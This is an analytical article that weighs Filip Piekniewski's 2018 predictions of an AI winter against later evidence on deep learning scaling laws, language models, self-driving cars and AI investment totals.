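# How Filip Piekniewski's AI winter predictions fared against the deep learning boom

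## What Piekniewski predicted in 2018 and why

Filip Piekniewski is a Polish researcher in computer vision and robotics who has worked in American industry since 2010. On 28 May 2018 he published a blog post, *AI winter is well on its way*, predicting that the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) would end in an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall sharply after the field fails to meet high expectations. In later posts he made more specific forecasts, mostly about self-driving cars, and argued more broadly against the belief that machines will soon match or surpass human intelligence.

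His target was deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on very large sets of examples. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, engineers feed it examples, measure the error in its answers, and adjust the parameters to reduce that error. Piekniewski (2019) recounts in *A brief story of Silicon Valley's affair with AI* that Silicon Valley noticed deep learning around 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and his students won the contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that served as the standard test of image recognition. Their network became known as AlexNet.

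AI had been through two winters by then. Grunewald, in *The prospect of an AI winter*, dates them to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, and defines a new one as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. The first came after the Lighthill Report of 1973, a critique of British AI research. Pathmind's *AI winter* notes that the report stressed how the possibilities a program must search can multiply faster than computing power. The second followed the boom in expert systems, large collections of hand-written rules that proved brittle and costly to maintain. At the same time, personal computers destroyed much of the market for the expensive machines that ran most AI software (*AI Winter Sets In*).

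In Piekniewski's account of these episodes, researchers overpromised, funding agencies believed them, and the money froze. He thought venture capitalists were easier to fool than the agencies had been. In *AI winter - update*, from October 2018, he drew a direct parallel with the 1980s. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, was promoting "software 2.0", the idea that engineers will train programs instead of writing them. This reminded Piekniewski of the old hope that computers would program themselves from logical specifications, and he was "pretty certain" it would end the same way.

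### Career

Piekniewski developed his doubts as a neural network researcher. In his biographical note, *Who am I?*, he describes studying computer science in Toruń in the early 2000s, when colleagues thought it odd to train even a perceptron, a very simple neural network. He moved on to models closer to biology, including spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses as brain cells do. In early 2010, after defending his doctorate in Warsaw, he joined Brain Corporation, which the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich was starting.

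There he read a lot of neuroscience, then tried to apply machine learning to robots. He found it "quite shocking" how hard it was to make a robot know anything relevant about its surroundings. He and his colleagues concluded that deep learning solved the wrong problem for robotics, and in 2015 they received $1 million from DARPA, the US defence research agency, to pursue an alternative. When the money ran out, the company changed direction and the group broke up, though a few members carried on after hours at their own expense.

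When he wrote the AI winter post, Piekniewski was working on computer vision at Koh Young Research America, according to *Get ready for AI winter* (2018), an episode of the podcast Data Science at Home. He wrote as a practitioner who knew what deployed vision systems had to do, and also as co-inventor of a competing method that had lost its funding. He later moved to Accel Robotics, where he worked on cashierless stores.

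### The argument of the May 2018 post

Piekniewski thought the optimistic story about AI had begun to break down, because well-known researchers had gone quieter in public and new papers looked "evolutionary" where earlier ones had looked "revolutionary". He granted that the field still looked healthy on the surface. NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was oversold, corporate press releases were full of AI, and Elon Musk was still promising self-driving cars.

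He also argued that deep learning gained relatively little from scaling, the practice of improving a model by increasing its size, training data and computing power. Under the heading "Deep learning (does not) scale", he cited a chart of computing power from the AI laboratory OpenAI as evidence. He said that networks far larger than AlexNet were not proportionally more capable, and that extra computing power helped little without at least ten times more data, which in practice only simulated games could supply.

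His next and most important evidence came from self-driving cars, a real-world application where he expected deep learning's failure to show first. Tesla had sold customers a self-driving option that did not yet exist, and an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. He also cited better-known doubters. The psychologist Gary Marcus had published long critiques of deep learning, and Hinton had told an interviewer that the field might have to start over.

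Piekniewski's conclusion compares an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is "almost certain" to come at some point, though nobody can predict when. He wrote that signs of a "huge decline" in deep learning, and probably in AI generally, were in plain sight but hidden from most people by an intense narrative. He had no idea how deep the winter would be or what would follow it, but he was "fairly positive it is coming, perhaps sooner rather than later."

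Piekniewski set no date and named no measure of decline, so no single good year for AI could refute him. He also didn't claim that enthusiasm was already fading, and a week later, in *AI winter addendum*, Piekniewski (2018) corrected readers who thought he had. He argued that hype is a lagging indicator and that a winter becomes official only when nobody is left to buy, long after early-stage funding has dried up.

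### Moravec's paradox and the trouble with correlations

Piekniewski based his forecast on a theory of what neural networks cannot learn. The theory starts from Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec set out in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that computers reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests fairly easily, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing the difficulty, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and only seems hard.

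In *Rebooting AI*, a ten-point statement of his position from June 2018, Piekniewski called the paradox the central problem of AI. He described reality as an endless collection of games whose rules keep changing, and argued that beating every human at a game with fixed rules shows almost nothing about a machine's ability to cope when the rules change. He distinguished automation, which covers tasks that people can spell out, from autonomy, which covers tasks such as driving that require handling events nobody foresaw.

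Piekniewski argued that a network trained on millions of pictures learns which patterns go together but nothing about the processes that produce them. It can be trained on millions of photographs of apples on trees, he wrote, without ever learning about gravity. Labels don't help much, because common sense consists of things so obvious that no one thinks to label them. The winter post added a more technical argument. A camera image contains thousands of numbers but a driving command only a few, so training gets little guidance per image and can easily settle on accidental regularities that give the right answer. Years later, in *Ai Reflections*, he described the reliance on correlation in place of causal understanding as the "fatal weakness" of contemporary AI.

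He had evidence for part of this. In the June addendum he listed recent papers showing that image classifiers performed substantially worse on a fresh test set collected to resemble the old one, and that small shifts and rotations, or in some cases a change to one pixel, could make them misclassify an image. These results show that the classifiers of 2018 relied on fragile cues. They can't show whether the fragility was inherent to neural networks, as his forecast required, or came from the size and training of the ones then in use.

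Piekniewski also used the theory to predict which businesses would suffer. In a later essay, *AI - the no bullshit approach*, he reasoned that any learned system will make errors at a rate of a few percent, so its usefulness depends on how much harm an error does and whether anyone can undo it. A cashierless store can refund a customer it charged for the wrong item, and it can make money at 95% or 98% performance, but nobody can undo a car's crash into a parked fire engine. Cars also operate in an open environment where unfamiliar situations keep arising, and their errors compound instead of averaging out. This is his most careful case against self-driving cars, and it does not depend on Moravec's paradox.

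Normal Tech argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, but AI researchers ignore these because they don't find them interesting. The remaining tasks make it seem that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Computer vision was a favourite example of the paradox until deep learning made rapid progress on object recognition around 2012. If Normal Tech is right, forecasters can't use the paradox to predict which problem AI will solve next. The objection doesn't undermine Piekniewski's argument about correlations, which concerns how a network learns and makes no claim about a general ranking of tasks.

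### The Predictive Vision Model

His alternative was to let a machine learn from raw video by predicting what it will see next. The video needs no labels, because the next frame supplies the correct answer. To predict well, the system should have to learn how objects move, how shadows fall across them and how their appearance changes. Labelled photographs leave out this physical common sense. *Unsupervised Learning from Continuous Video in a Scalable Predictive Recurrent Network* (Piekniewski, Laurent and colleagues, 2016) described a working version, the Predictive Vision Model.

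The model is a pyramid of small, identical units. Each video frame measures 96 by 96 pixels, and the program cuts it into 256 tiles, one for each unit in the bottom layer. Five smaller layers sit above, ending in a single unit at the top. At every time step a unit computes

*H* = σ(*W*ₕ · [*P*, *D*, *I*, *E*, *C*])

*P*\*(next) = σ(*Wₚ* · *H*)

Here *P* is the unit's current input, *D* its change since the previous step, *I* a running average and *E* the error of the last prediction. *C* is context, made up of the recent outputs of neighbouring units, units higher up and the unit itself. The *W* terms are learned weights, and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. *H* holds only 49 numbers, fewer than half the 108 in a bottom-layer tile, so the unit has to compress this information. It uses *H* to predict its next input, *P*\*. When the real input arrives, the unit compares the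 two and adjusts its weights. It also passes *H* upward as input for the next layer, and sideways and down as context.

In a standard deep network of the time, information flowed mostly one way, from image to label, and training sent a single error signal back through all the layers. In the Predictive Vision Model, each unit instead corrects itself locally, and feedback runs throughout the network.

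Piekniewski and colleagues tested the design on tracking a moving object through a video, a task they chose because a one-year-old could be expected to manage it. They reported that the model matched or beat the leading trackers, including when it learned mostly from unlabelled video and trained only briefly with labels. These results are respectable support for learning by prediction, but they cover a single task, with a dataset the team assembled because existing ones did not suit the model. They do not show whether the method could drive a car or run a robot. Piekniewski called the model a step in the right direction and "certainly not the last step".

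### "The Church of AGI"

By 2023 much of his criticism had shifted from the technology to its believers. In *The Church of AGI*, Piekniewski (2023) wrote as a former Catholic who saw familiar religious habits in the technology world. He likened the singularity, the supposed moment when machine progress runs beyond human control or comprehension, to a second coming of Jesus that is always near but never arrives. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. He called it a "magical idol", too vague to define and so open to whatever anyone hoped or feared. In his account, its priests announced that computers would replace doctors within five years, and they stood to profit from being believed.

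He traced part of the problem to Alan Turing, who had proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for human in conversation. Piekniewski argued that a field whose founding test is fooling people will be good at producing illusions. He conceded that there was "absolutely no question" that there had been progress. Computers had become much better at recognising things in scenes and at translating, and he thought many people were using these tools sensibly.

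Piekniewski's comparison with religion is about motives and social behaviour, and people can hold a true belief for religious reasons. His argument about forecasting is that believers extrapolate exponential trends that are bound to break before reaching the predicted point. He repeated it in *Singularity missed* (2024), applying it to a well-known chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that matches the growth of computing power to the brains of various animals. He estimated that the chart's predictions were already off by at least 23 years.

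### Reception

Piekniewski's winter post had well over 100,000 views within nine days and, by his own count, nearly 250,000 by late October 2018. He listed Bloomberg, Forbes, Politico and the BBC among the outlets that picked it up. VentureBeat's *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018) was a lightly edited reprint, and Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) cited him as a critic who thought deep learning had slowed. Readers argued about the post on Hacker News and Reddit, where a main complaint was that he had left out Waymo, Google's self-driving car project and the leader in the field. Piekniewski took the post's popularity as near proof that something was wrong behind the scenes, but it shows only that many people wanted to read about the possibility.

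The post was still drawing criticism around July 2025, when the user darkhorse13 resubmitted it to Hacker News and a commenter complained that its formula was to "cherry-pick some disappointments".

### The claims and their deadlines

Nearly all of Piekniewski's forecasts with dates concern Tesla, and he made them in 2019. In May, he dismissed Musk's promise of a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) in *AI circus, mid 2019 update*. In November, he gave a timetable for self-driving cars and warned about electricity costs in *AI update, late 2019*. He seldom said what would prove him wrong, so most of the claims have to be judged by the plain meaning of his words.

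| Subject | Claim | Stated | Deadline | What would count as right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Extra computing power buys little without far more data, which only simulated games can supply | May 2018 | None | Right if much larger networks barely improve on real-world tasks; wrong if they keep improving |
| Scaling | Electricity bills will end the rapid growth of AI computing | November 2019 | "Soon" | Right if power costs halt the growth; wrong if it continues |
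| Money and interest | An AI winter is coming | May 2018 | None ("perhaps sooner rather than later") | Right if funding and interest fall sharply; harder to defend with each year that they rise |
| Money and interest | The AI bubble is already bursting | May 2019 | None, but the claim is about the present | Right if funding drops soon after; wrong if it holds or grows |
| Self-driving cars | No chance of a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | May 2019 | End of 2020 | Wrong if Tesla has them on the road by then |
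| Self-driving cars | No fully autonomous Tesla in 2020, and most likely none through 2023 | November 2019 | End of 2020; end of 2023 | Wrong if any Tesla drives itself without human supervision by then |
| Self-driving cars | Nothing "really usable" by 2025; without a scientific breakthrough, a wait of decades, except perhaps for slow services confined to small mapped areas | November 2019 | 2025 for the first part | Right if only such limited services exist; wrong if driverless cars carry the public at normal speeds in ordinary traffic |
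| Robots and general AI | General AI stays a "pipe dream" while the field neglects what infants and animals do easily | March 2019 | None | Right if machines stay narrow and clumsy; wrong if they become generally capable without first solving perception and movement |

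## The claim that deep learning does not scale

Piekniewski took his evidence against scaling from a chart in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published on 16 May, twelve days before his winter post. Using estimates for well-known AI systems, OpenAI found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Piekniewski accepted the figures but asked how much the extra computing power had improved the models. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, and he asked whether newer models, if they had a thousand times as many, were a thousand or even a hundred times as capable.

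### The plateau on ImageNet

The chart's unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in one day at a quadrillion operations per second. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives the estimates used for several of the points.

| System | Task | Petaflop/s-days | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0058 | 1 |
| VGG | Image recognition | about 0.1 | about 20 |
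| ResNet | Image recognition | about 0.12 | about 20 |
| Xception | Image recognition | 5.0 | about 860 |
| Neural machine translation | Translation | 79 | about 14,000 |

Piekniewski thought image recognition had levelled off by about 100 times AlexNet's computing power. VGG and ResNet needed less than that, and Xception used far more but did only slightly better. Translation programs used all the computing power available and, he thought, still "sucked", though less than before. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves, were at the far end of the chart. They could use so much computing power because the simulated games kept producing new data, and he saw no practical equivalent outside games.

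In November 2019 Piekniewski repeated the argument with larger numbers. He wrote that computing power for AI had risen about 10,000-fold since 2015, yet top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (the share of photographs a network labels correctly on its first guess) had "barely moved". He admitted that this was "probably not the best measure" but found the contrast striking.

The contrast is partly an artefact, because the 10,000-fold figure describes the growth of the largest training runs of any kind, and the largest on OpenAI's chart were for systems learning to play games. The figure is little evidence of how image recognition would improve with 10,000 times more computing power. OpenAI's chart plots only computing power and date, not performance. In the accompanying text, OpenAI wrote that within many domains more computing power "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but acknowledged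 that it sometimes just exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms.

ImageNet accuracy also can't pass 100%, and ambiguous or mistaken labels put the practical limit lower, so a nearly solved test can't measure much further improvement. Piekniewski partly recognized this. In his 2018 post, he said AlexNet had "essentially" solved ImageNet, and in June 2020 he told researchers to forget about benchmarks because the visual ones were largely saturated. By then he was calling machine learning "somewhat scalable", with severe limits.

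Progress continued even on ImageNet. Mind Matters (2021) quotes an analysis by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that by 2018 the network NASNet-A had halved AlexNet's error rate using more than 1,000 times the computing power. They estimated that in practice the computing power required grew with at least the ninth power of the improvement, so doubling performance took about 500 times as much (2⁹ = 512). These findings support Piekniewski's view that returns were poor, but not his view that they had run out.

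Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, said in remarks quoted by the blog Zbigatron that deep learning "tends to behave better" when scaled and can solve broader tasks, but that the rate of progress was not sustainable. Piekniewski's critics in 2018 mostly challenged him on other matters. His June addendum answered them on hype, applications and Waymo, and did not return to the chart.

### GPT-2 and the missing data

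His argument about data was stronger, because a larger network does need more examples. But he missed text, which nobody has to label. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the correct answer is already in the document. His Predictive Vision Model learned from video on the same principle.

The network design that made this work, the transformer, was already available. An appendix to OpenAI's analysis lists the 2017 paper that introduced it among important results that needed only modest computing power, in this case 0.089 petaflop/s-days. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. The company withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse.

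Piekniewski wrote that May that GPT-2 produced reasonable-looking text but he couldn't see a use for it "beyond amusement". In August two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated the full model with about $50,000 of free cloud computing, as Hackaday's *AI Poised to Turn the Internet into Gibberish* (2019) reported. Piekniewski wrote in November that the world had not imploded, since the model was one more "gibberish manufacturing machine" that understood nothing of what it generated. To support this, Piekniewski (2019), in *The musings of a transformer*, published text that GPT-2 had generated from bits of his own articles and invited future historians to decide whether they were impressed. The text wanders from public transport to small satellites to the probability of a coin toss.

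"Gibberish" is a fair enough description of that output, but others saw more in the program. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called its text "astoundingly humanlike", and Hackaday agreed that it was mostly good for gibberish but expected coherent text "very soon". Piekniewski was judging one model at one size, while the dispute over scaling was about what a larger model would do.

### What the scaling laws measured

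When Piekniewski wrote the winter post, there was already evidence on whether deep learning scales. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) credits Joel Hestness and colleagues with showing in 2017 that the performance of deep learning often changes predictably with model size, data and computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured the effect across a very wide range. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and recorded each model's loss on text it had not seen.

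The loss is a measure of surprise. If a model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the researchers averaged this over all the tokens. When they chose the best model size for each budget and supplied enough data, the result followed a simple formula, or scaling law:

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

Here *L* is the loss, *C* the computing power and *C*₀ a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, a cut of about 11%. A thousand times cuts it by about 29%, and halving it takes about a million times. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end, though they said it would have to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

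Piekniewski was right by the measure in his post. A thousand times the computing power does not make a model a thousand times better, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote of "diminishing returns". But Piekniewski also thought that a vastly larger network would not be qualitatively better, and the small percentages are misleading on that point.

Suppose the loss falls by 29%, from 3.0 to 2.12. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to uncertainty among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.12 to about 8. Some of the loss is unavoidable. Kaplan and colleagues guessed, very roughly, that this part might be about 1.7. If so, the same fall removes about two-thirds of the error that a better model could remove.

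An average also doesn't show where the improvement comes. Much of a sentence follows from grammar and stock phrases, which a small model already predicts well. The remaining errors include errors on rarer tokens, such as the last digit of a sum or the culprit's name at the end of a detective story. Getting these right barely moves the average, but a model that can finish the sum can do something its predecessor couldn't. The difference is larger on long tasks. If a task takes 50 steps and every step must be right, a model with 95% accuracy per step succeeds about 8% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy about 61%.

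Kaplan and colleagues raised the possibility that "more is different", which others would have to test on real tasks. An early test came in May 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its input. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took GPT-3 as a sign of what further scaling would bring, and noted that researchers showed little interest. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalled a consensus that GPT-3 was "disappointing", given its cost and moderate gains on benchmarks, and judged that the hypothesis had held up. Others who knew the field evidently shared Piekniewski's scepticism.

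Gary Marcus objected instead that these scaling laws measure the wrong thing. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), he argued that predicting words is not the same as comprehension and that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, though he also wrote that scaling had "undeniably helped". His caution about extrapolation is sound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats a scaling law as a local fit to measurements, with slopes that differ from one setting to another.

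### How much more data

Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra computing power on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this starved the models of data. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss to a formula with separate terms for size and data:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

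*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the unavoidable loss, and the other letters are constants fitted to the measurements. If engineers enlarge the model but not the training data, the middle term shrinks towards zero while the last term stays the same. Each enlargement then reduces the loss by less than the one before, much as Piekniewski had said.

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* operations. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that, to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computing power, parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Ten times the computing power then calls for about 3.2 times as many of each, and a hundred times calls for about ten times as many. Piekniewski's guess of an "order of magnitude more data samples", written about a plateau at 100 times AlexNet's computing power, was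 very close to this figure.

They tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Its training used the same amount of computation as that of Gopher, an earlier model four times its size that was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now often go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The need for data was real and kept growing, but ordinary text met it for years, so Piekniewski was wrong about where the data could come from.

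### Photographs again

Language might have been a special case, but Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) came close to testing his claim in his own field, vision. For *Scaling Vision Transformers*, they trained image recognition models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on 1 million to 3 billion images, and varied the computing power more than 10,000-fold. The error fell along a power law over more than two orders of magnitude of computing power. At the highest computing power, it flattened towards a level above zero, which they linked to a performance ceiling in ImageNet itself.

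The largest model in "Scaling Vision Transformers" set a record of 90.45% on ImageNet, about 3 points above BiT-L, an older network. Its lead over BiT-L was nearly 12 points, 70.5% to 58.7%, on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from odd angles and in odd places, so ImageNet alone understated the improvement.

Zhai and colleagues also found that more data helped. One of their larger models could not get below 27% error with 30 million images but reached 19% with larger collections. The largest models still improved when the collection grew from 1 to 3 billion images. These were real images with rough, partly automatic labels, so even in vision, simulated games were not the only large source of data.

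Two parts of Piekniewski's case still hold after the experiment. The record model's accuracy dropped to 83.3% on ImageNet-v2, a fresh set of photographs resembling the original test, so the fragility he listed in June 2018 remained. Vision models also scaled later and less than language models. When *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) described its model, the largest comparable one had 4 billion parameters, while the largest language models had more than 100 billion.

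### "Ai Reflections"

In *Ai Reflections*, written in April 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous and GPT-4 was a month old, Piekniewski had mostly shifted his argument from size to the way people measured performance. He objected that an average counts every mistake equally and lets successes cancel failures, whereas in real life one fatal mistake can matter more than many small ones. He wrote that training has the same flaw, since a single counterexample that should disprove a theory "will get voted out" by the supporting examples.

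His second complaint was that language models have no goal connected to truth. They learn to produce a probable next word, and they pick up at most "a whiff" of truthfulness, because people write down some falsehoods less often than facts. On this view, a model can't lie, since it isn't trying to report anything, and its fabrications are a normal product of its design. This describes next-word training accurately, but it doesn't settle how much truth a model has to absorb to predict text well, or what further training can add.

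In his own tests, Piekniewski reported that "GPT" (he didn't say which version) failed almost all his programming questions, which he had chosen to be unlike standard interview problems. He found ChatGPT terrible at mathematics and logic and GPT-4 much better, and suspected that OpenAI had quietly added conventional mathematical software. He published neither the questions nor the answers behind these judgments or his remark that half of GPT's output was invented, so nobody can repeat the tests on a later model.

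Piekniewski also conceded in the post that language models, like his own vision model, learn by predicting what comes next, and that they "show just how powerful that paradigm can be". The boom had thus borne out the learning principle he proposed in 2016. He still thought language was the wrong material, a "distant projection" of the real world, and wanted to see the method applied to raw video.

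### Proofs, programs and reinforcement learning

Proofs and computer programs are a hard test for a system that is right only on average, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof or break a program. But computers can help check both. Mathematicians write proofs in languages such as Lean so that a computer can verify every step. Programmers routinely test their software, though tests catch only some mistakes.

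When an external checker rejects wrong answers, a model can fabricate any number of bad steps and still succeed, as long as it eventually finds good ones. The checker provides the connection to truth that Piekniewski said the training objective lacked.

Developers now build such checkers into training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A computer can often score a mathematical answer or a piece of code. Raschka (2025) wrote in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that developers were applying this method mainly to mathematics and code.

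The shift came as scaling up pre-training, the initial stage of learning from raw text, seemed to be yielding less. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading believer in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from it had plateaued. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* (2024) treats this as a major admission, but notes that his new company had less money than its rivals, which gave him a reason to say it. In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, Sparks cites reports that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, was not reliably better than GPT-4.

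Marcus claimed vindication for his argument against pure scaling in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, but in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* he accepted that improvement from 2020 to 2022 was rapid and said his point was that later gains were smaller. That is a fair account of the pre-training evidence. Larger models and more text drove the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the later progress in mathematics and programming. The two contributions are hard to separate precisely, because reinforcement learning starts from a network that large-scale pre-training has already made capable.

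None of this makes the 2018 claim correct, because it was about deep learning as a whole. Reinforcement learning on a neural network, which is how AlphaGo Zero mastered Go, is still deep learning. Piekniewski set the game results aside on the grounds that only a simulated game could generate and score endless examples. Proof checkers and software tests now do the same for valuable work in mathematics and programming. He had identified a condition under which computing power is very effective, but he was wrong to think that only games met it in practice.

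### Errors that remain

His complaint about errors has held up better where no checker exists. In January 2025 Apple planned to disable AI summaries of news notifications. The month before, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) had argued against letting a language model summarize headlines without human review, because it could misinform readers in too many ways. Apple's model was small, with about 3 billion parameters, so the episode is weak evidence about the largest models.

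Apple's trouble with false headlines fits Piekniewski's 2020 rule about how much harm errors do and whether anyone can undo them. A programmer can reject a bad code change before it does harm, but a reader who believes a false headline may never learn that it was false.

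## The claim that money and interest would dry up

In the winter post, Piekniewski examined the behavior of prominent researchers and companies for signs that interest was fading. He called this evidence "just the body language", since nobody was admitting to a decline.

### The signs of 2018

He started with the Twitter account of Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and Baidu and was one of the field's most vocal promoters. Ng had posted 0.802 tweets a day in 2016, 0.668 in 2017 and only 0.263 in 2018 up to 24 May, or about 38 tweets. But in the same data, Ng's rate also fell by almost half in 2015, to 0.320, and corporate investment in AI rose by a third that year, so the indicator had already failed once.

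Piekniewski also noted that the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun had moved from head of research at Facebook to chief AI scientist. He saw this as a symbolic step down, but a change of title is weak evidence about a company's budget. He wrote that DeepMind had shown nothing "breathtaking" since AlphaGo Zero, which had come out only seven months earlier. Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, was still funding it, and *AI Winter Sets In* puts the cost at $570 million as of 2018.

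Finally, leading researchers were meeting officials in Canada and France, and Piekniewski believed they were trying to secure future grants. He inferred that interest within Google and Facebook was "slowly winding down". The meetings could equally have happened because governments wanted a share of a growing field. A year later, Ontario reportedly cut its AI spending, including money for Hinton's Vector Institute. Piekniewski had taken researchers' pursuit of government money as a bad sign, and he took this cut as one too, calling it the "first serious frostbite of the incoming winter".

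### Investment since 2018

In *The prospect of an AI winter*, Grunewald sets the threshold for a winter at a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment. The investment totals in Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, combine private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

| Year | Corporate AI investment ($ billion) | Change on previous year |
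|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% |

The largest fall, from 2021 to 2023, was 44%, about $21 billion short of the threshold. Grunewald didn't specify whether to correct for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 12% between those two years, so the 2023 total is roughly $179 billion in 2021 dollars, a fall of just over 50%. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) also corrects this series for inflation. With that correction, AI narrowly met Grunewald's definition of a winter. He was writing in March 2023, during this decline, and put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%.

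This result is close enough to the threshold to call for caution. In a footnote to *The prospect of an AI winter*, Grunewald cited a 49% fall in corporate AI investment from 2014 to 2015, but the current AI Index shows a rise over the same period. Our World in Data also warns that single large deals can cause spikes, and that interest rates and investor sentiment can change the totals for reasons unrelated to AI.

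Piekniewski had expected start-up funding to dry up first, but private investment, which includes venture capital, fell by only 28% from 2021 to 2023, or about 36% after inflation, while mergers and acquisitions fell by 53%. Even at its low point in 2023, total investment was two and a half times its 2018 level, or about double after inflation.

The series also leaves out what large technology companies spend on their own data centres and research, which has become a major part of the boom. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That figure excludes construction they paid for out of profits.

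An AI winter also requires interest to fall, but interest rose sharply during the slump in investment. Grunewald noted that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, reportedly had 100 million monthly users two months later. In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Stanford HAI put adoption of generative AI at close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, although the US figure was only 28%.

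### Five years of updates

In his June 2018 addendum, Piekniewski wrote that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI, and so would each start-up that quietly folded. By May 2019 he had named three robotics companies that had closed, Rethink Robotics, Jibo and Anki. Taken literally, his rule meant that those closures alone would have driven away seven-eighths of the investors. He was no doubt exaggerating, but investment rose by 30% that year.

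In October 2018 Piekniewski promised to revisit his claims periodically and expected the bubble to take "a while" to deflate. He now had better evidence than Ng's tweets. François Chollet, who wrote the deep learning library Keras, had said that progress was the slowest in five years, even though about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014. Chollet was judging the research, but by his estimate the field was still attracting people very quickly.

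By May 2019 Piekniewski had gone from forecasting an AI winter to claiming that "the AI bubble is bursting". He made fun of OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the company had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might. Altman planned to build a generally intelligent system and ask it how to earn investors a return. Piekniewski called the company "a total scam". His doubts about its business were reasonable in 2019, but in March 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and Stanford HAI describes revenue at the leading AI companies as growing at historically fast rates. Their spending on computing power has also grown sharply.

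Later in 2019, Piekniewski saw signs of cooling "all over the place". In a January 2020 BBC report, summarized on Slashdot, some researchers also thought the hype might be about to cool, though several preferred the term "AI autumn".

In *DeflAition*, Piekniewski (2020) expected the pandemic to cause severe economic damage and the downturn to have "a huge impact" on AI. Investment in AI more than doubled in 2020.

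In *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality*, published in May 2021, Piekniewski (2021) recalled his prediction that the abrupt end of self-driving dreams would finish off the wave of AI hype built on deep learning. He admitted that this had taken longer than he anticipated, but he was "still pretty convinced" and said the hype was now "deflating pretty strongly". This was his best-timed statement about money, because funding peaked in 2021 and then fell for two years. But the fall ended with a boom in language models, which were also deep learning.

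By April 2023, Piekniewski estimated that AI had consumed at least $100 billion, enough for ten large nuclear power plants, and asked whether this would prove to be a "massive misallocation of capital". He left the question open, writing "Time will tell." His estimate was far too low. The AI Index totals for 2013 to 2022 add up to more than $1.1 trillion, though much of that paid for shares in existing companies rather than new work. According to Grunewald, McKinsey had put investment in self-driving vehicles alone at over $100 billion.

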